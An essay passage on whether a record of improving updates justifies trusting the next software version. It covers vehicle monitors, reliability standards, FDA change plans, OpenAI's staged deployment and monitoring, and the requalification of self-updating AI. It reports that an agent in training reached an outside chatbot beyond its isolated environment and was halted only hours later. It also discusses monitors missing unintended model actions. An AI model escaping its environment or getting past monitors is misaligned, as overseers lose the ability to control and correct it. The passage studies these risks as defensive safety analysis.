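The update reduces the driving software's errors by 70%, but the errors that get past the monitor rise about 3.5-fold because the unchanged monitor now catches only 83% of errors, down from 98.5%. Bishop and colleagues therefore hold that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without reference to the particular vehicle it is used on.

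Engineers can partly correct for this. If they know how well the monitor catches each kind of error and how often the new version makes each kind, they can recalculate the total. They can't do this for errors nobody has seen yet.

Even a monitor's own record is hard to interpret. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done without the monitor, usually in simulation, and the result depends on the simulator.

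Engineers may also want to adjust the monitor. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) discusses an aircraft that taxis using a learned perception component, which a safety barrier disengages when the aircraft strays too far from its intended position. If operators relax the barrier to allow a larger deviation, the paper advises them to keep counting failures by the original limit. Otherwise the trend could improve simply because fewer events count as failures, even as the aircraft strays further.

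### What the rules ask for after a change

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has an annex on how much failure-free use can qualify existing software for each of its four safety levels. The annex is advisory. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its figures, and the last column here converts them for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive eight hours a day:

| Safety level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time for the fleet |
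|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 1 year |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 10 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 100 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A version that is on the road for two weeks collects 112,000 hours, less than 4% of what the lowest level requires. According to Daniels and Tudor, such methods restart the count after any change to the software unless the developer can justify why the earlier data still apply, and that justification would again be the no-harm premise.

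They also compare two programs that have each run for 10,000 hours. One never failed, while the other failed ten times and its programmers fixed all ten faults, which is the kind of record a growth trend always describes. Neither program has any known faults left, but only the first gives much confidence about the next 10,000 hours.

Other industries disagree about whether to use such statistics. DO-178C, the software standard for civil aviation, gives no guidance on reliability models, on the grounds that the available methods did not give trustworthy results. Western aviation regulators ask for proof that developers followed high-quality practices, according to Bishop and colleagues, while Britain's nuclear regulator also wants independent checks, including statistical testing. The nuclear approach looks easier to adapt to learned components, which undermine much of the conventional verification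 that aviation relies on. However, it has mostly been used for systems with less extreme reliability targets, because a reactor has several layers of protection.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 allows "proven in use" arguments for existing components and requires developers to manage changes. It covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, developers should keep revising the safety case based on actual operation.

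Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that several of these frameworks aim to ensure that a change doesn't make a system less safe, but don't specify how much weight a belief that the system is no less safe should have alongside new evidence. In practice, assessors often reuse the old record in full or discard it.

The US Food and Drug Administration comes closer to reviewing in advance the premise that updates do no harm. A company that makes a medical device with a learned component can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and their risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

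How much protection this gives depends on the tests. Suppose a plan lets a company retrain a program that detects strokes in brain scans as long as it finds at least 90% of them. The program could go from 96% to 94% and then to 91% without breaking the plan, even though each update made it worse. To rule that out, the tests would have to compare each update with the previous version.

Car makers in countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156 need an audited system for managing software updates and must check whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved. In the United States, regulators don't approve vehicle designs in advance, so a company can generally release an update and deal with any safety defect later through a recall.

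### What AI developers do

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It says that matching aviation or nuclear power is difficult partly because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. If so, an AI developer will also struggle to defend the premise that the latest update resembles the earlier ones.

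OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes a safety review before each move to the next stage, which covers the safeguards as well as the model. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated environment, testers check for specific failures, such as getting around security limits, and replay records of earlier coding work to see how the new model behaves. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the warnings its monitoring raised during internal use.

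This approach combines regression tests, staged release and monitoring. Its advantage is that the evidence comes from the new model itself, but it shares the weaknesses of those methods. Replayed work comes from the past, and employees use a model differently from the public. Internal deployment involves fewer users than public release, but a single failure could do more damage because the model can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code.

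Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring took up to 15 minutes to detect that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time people take to decide, so it matters that the halt is now also automatic when monitoring detects internet access.

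One OpenAI result resembles an argument from declining misbehaviour. To test a new monitoring system, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously taken actions its developers did not intend. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity.

This is encouraging evidence about the safeguards, but it compares safeguards, not successive models. The choice of tasks could also exaggerate the gain. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each bad action, and engineers replay only the actions it missed. It would catch about half of them the second time, even if it hadn't improved.

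A new model can also bring a danger that no earlier record covers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Earlier models may never have done this simply because they couldn't, so their record would be almost no evidence of how safe Astra is. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

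The law has begun to address new versions too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. The California law requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The developer must therefore look at the version again, but doesn't have to prove that it is no worse than the last one.

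### The case for relying on the trend anyway

Operators often have to choose between an old version with known faults and a new one with unknown faults, and a good trend is a reason to prefer the new one. Suppose 95% of a company's updates halve the failure rate and 5% double it. The expected rate after an update is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.575 times the old one, so installing every update is the right policy on average, even though one in twenty does harm. An operator who waited for proof that no update does harm would leave passengers exposed to faults that engineers had already fixed.

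A company whose failure rate has fallen over 50 updates has probably also learned to find, trace and repair failures. An assessor should therefore have more confidence in its next update than in the first release from an unknown company.

But the calculation depends on how bad the bad updates are. If they multiply the failure rate by 20 instead of 2, the expected rate becomes 1.475 times the old one, and installing every update makes things worse. The break-even multiplier is 10.5. A series of 50 updates would include two or three bad ones on average, which is too few to show how bad they can get. For fatal crashes, no version drives far enough for anyone to measure the multiplier.

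The premise that the update process has stayed the same is also weak. A company may switch to a new training method, or let AI write most of its code, partway through a series that looks smooth on a chart. The training data for learned components can change even when the engineers follow the same written procedure.

A safety case can reasonably cite a trend as a reason to expect an update to help, provided something else limits the damage if it doesn't. Staged release and rollback limit the damage from failures that show up quickly. For rare and severe failures, the design has to limit the damage, for example by restricting what the update can alter or by including a monitor that engineers have checked against the new version's errors.

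### Treating a self-update as a repair

The problem is worse if a system updates itself. Pan and colleagues consider AI systems that turn their own experience into lasting changes, possibly including changes to how they make later improvements. Such a system may have no fixed version for an assessor to study.

Their answer is to treat every self-update that the system keeps as a repair with a version number, and to qualify the system again each time:

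1. Record the exact configuration before and after the update, including any change to the model, its tools or its memory.
2. Have the new configuration tested independently of the system that produced it.
3. Compare the rate of failures before and after, using the same definition of failure and a record of exposure.
4. Require a person to confirm any change with serious consequences.

Pan and colleagues also want the safety argument to list in advance which changes would invalidate its evidence. This reverses the burden of proof in the trend argument. Developers can no longer presume that the next update is safe because earlier ones were, and must show that it is safe using its own results.

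Comparing failure rates between versions would limit how often a system may change. Suppose an agent service runs for 10,000 task-hours a day and fails twice per 1,000 task-hours. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 9,000 task-hours on each version, or roughly a day, so the service could update itself about once a day at most. For a severe failure that happens twice per 10 million task-hours, the same comparison takes 90 million task-hours on each version, or almost 25 years.

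For severe failures, the proposal therefore depends on the independent tests, human confirmation and controls outside the system. Pan and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, using a gate the agent cannot disable. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much such controls improve reliability in the field. Human confirmation also requires someone to decide which changes are serious enough to need it, and a system that modifies itself should not make that decision. The three or four lines of code that disabled telephone service in 1991 had looked too small to test in full.
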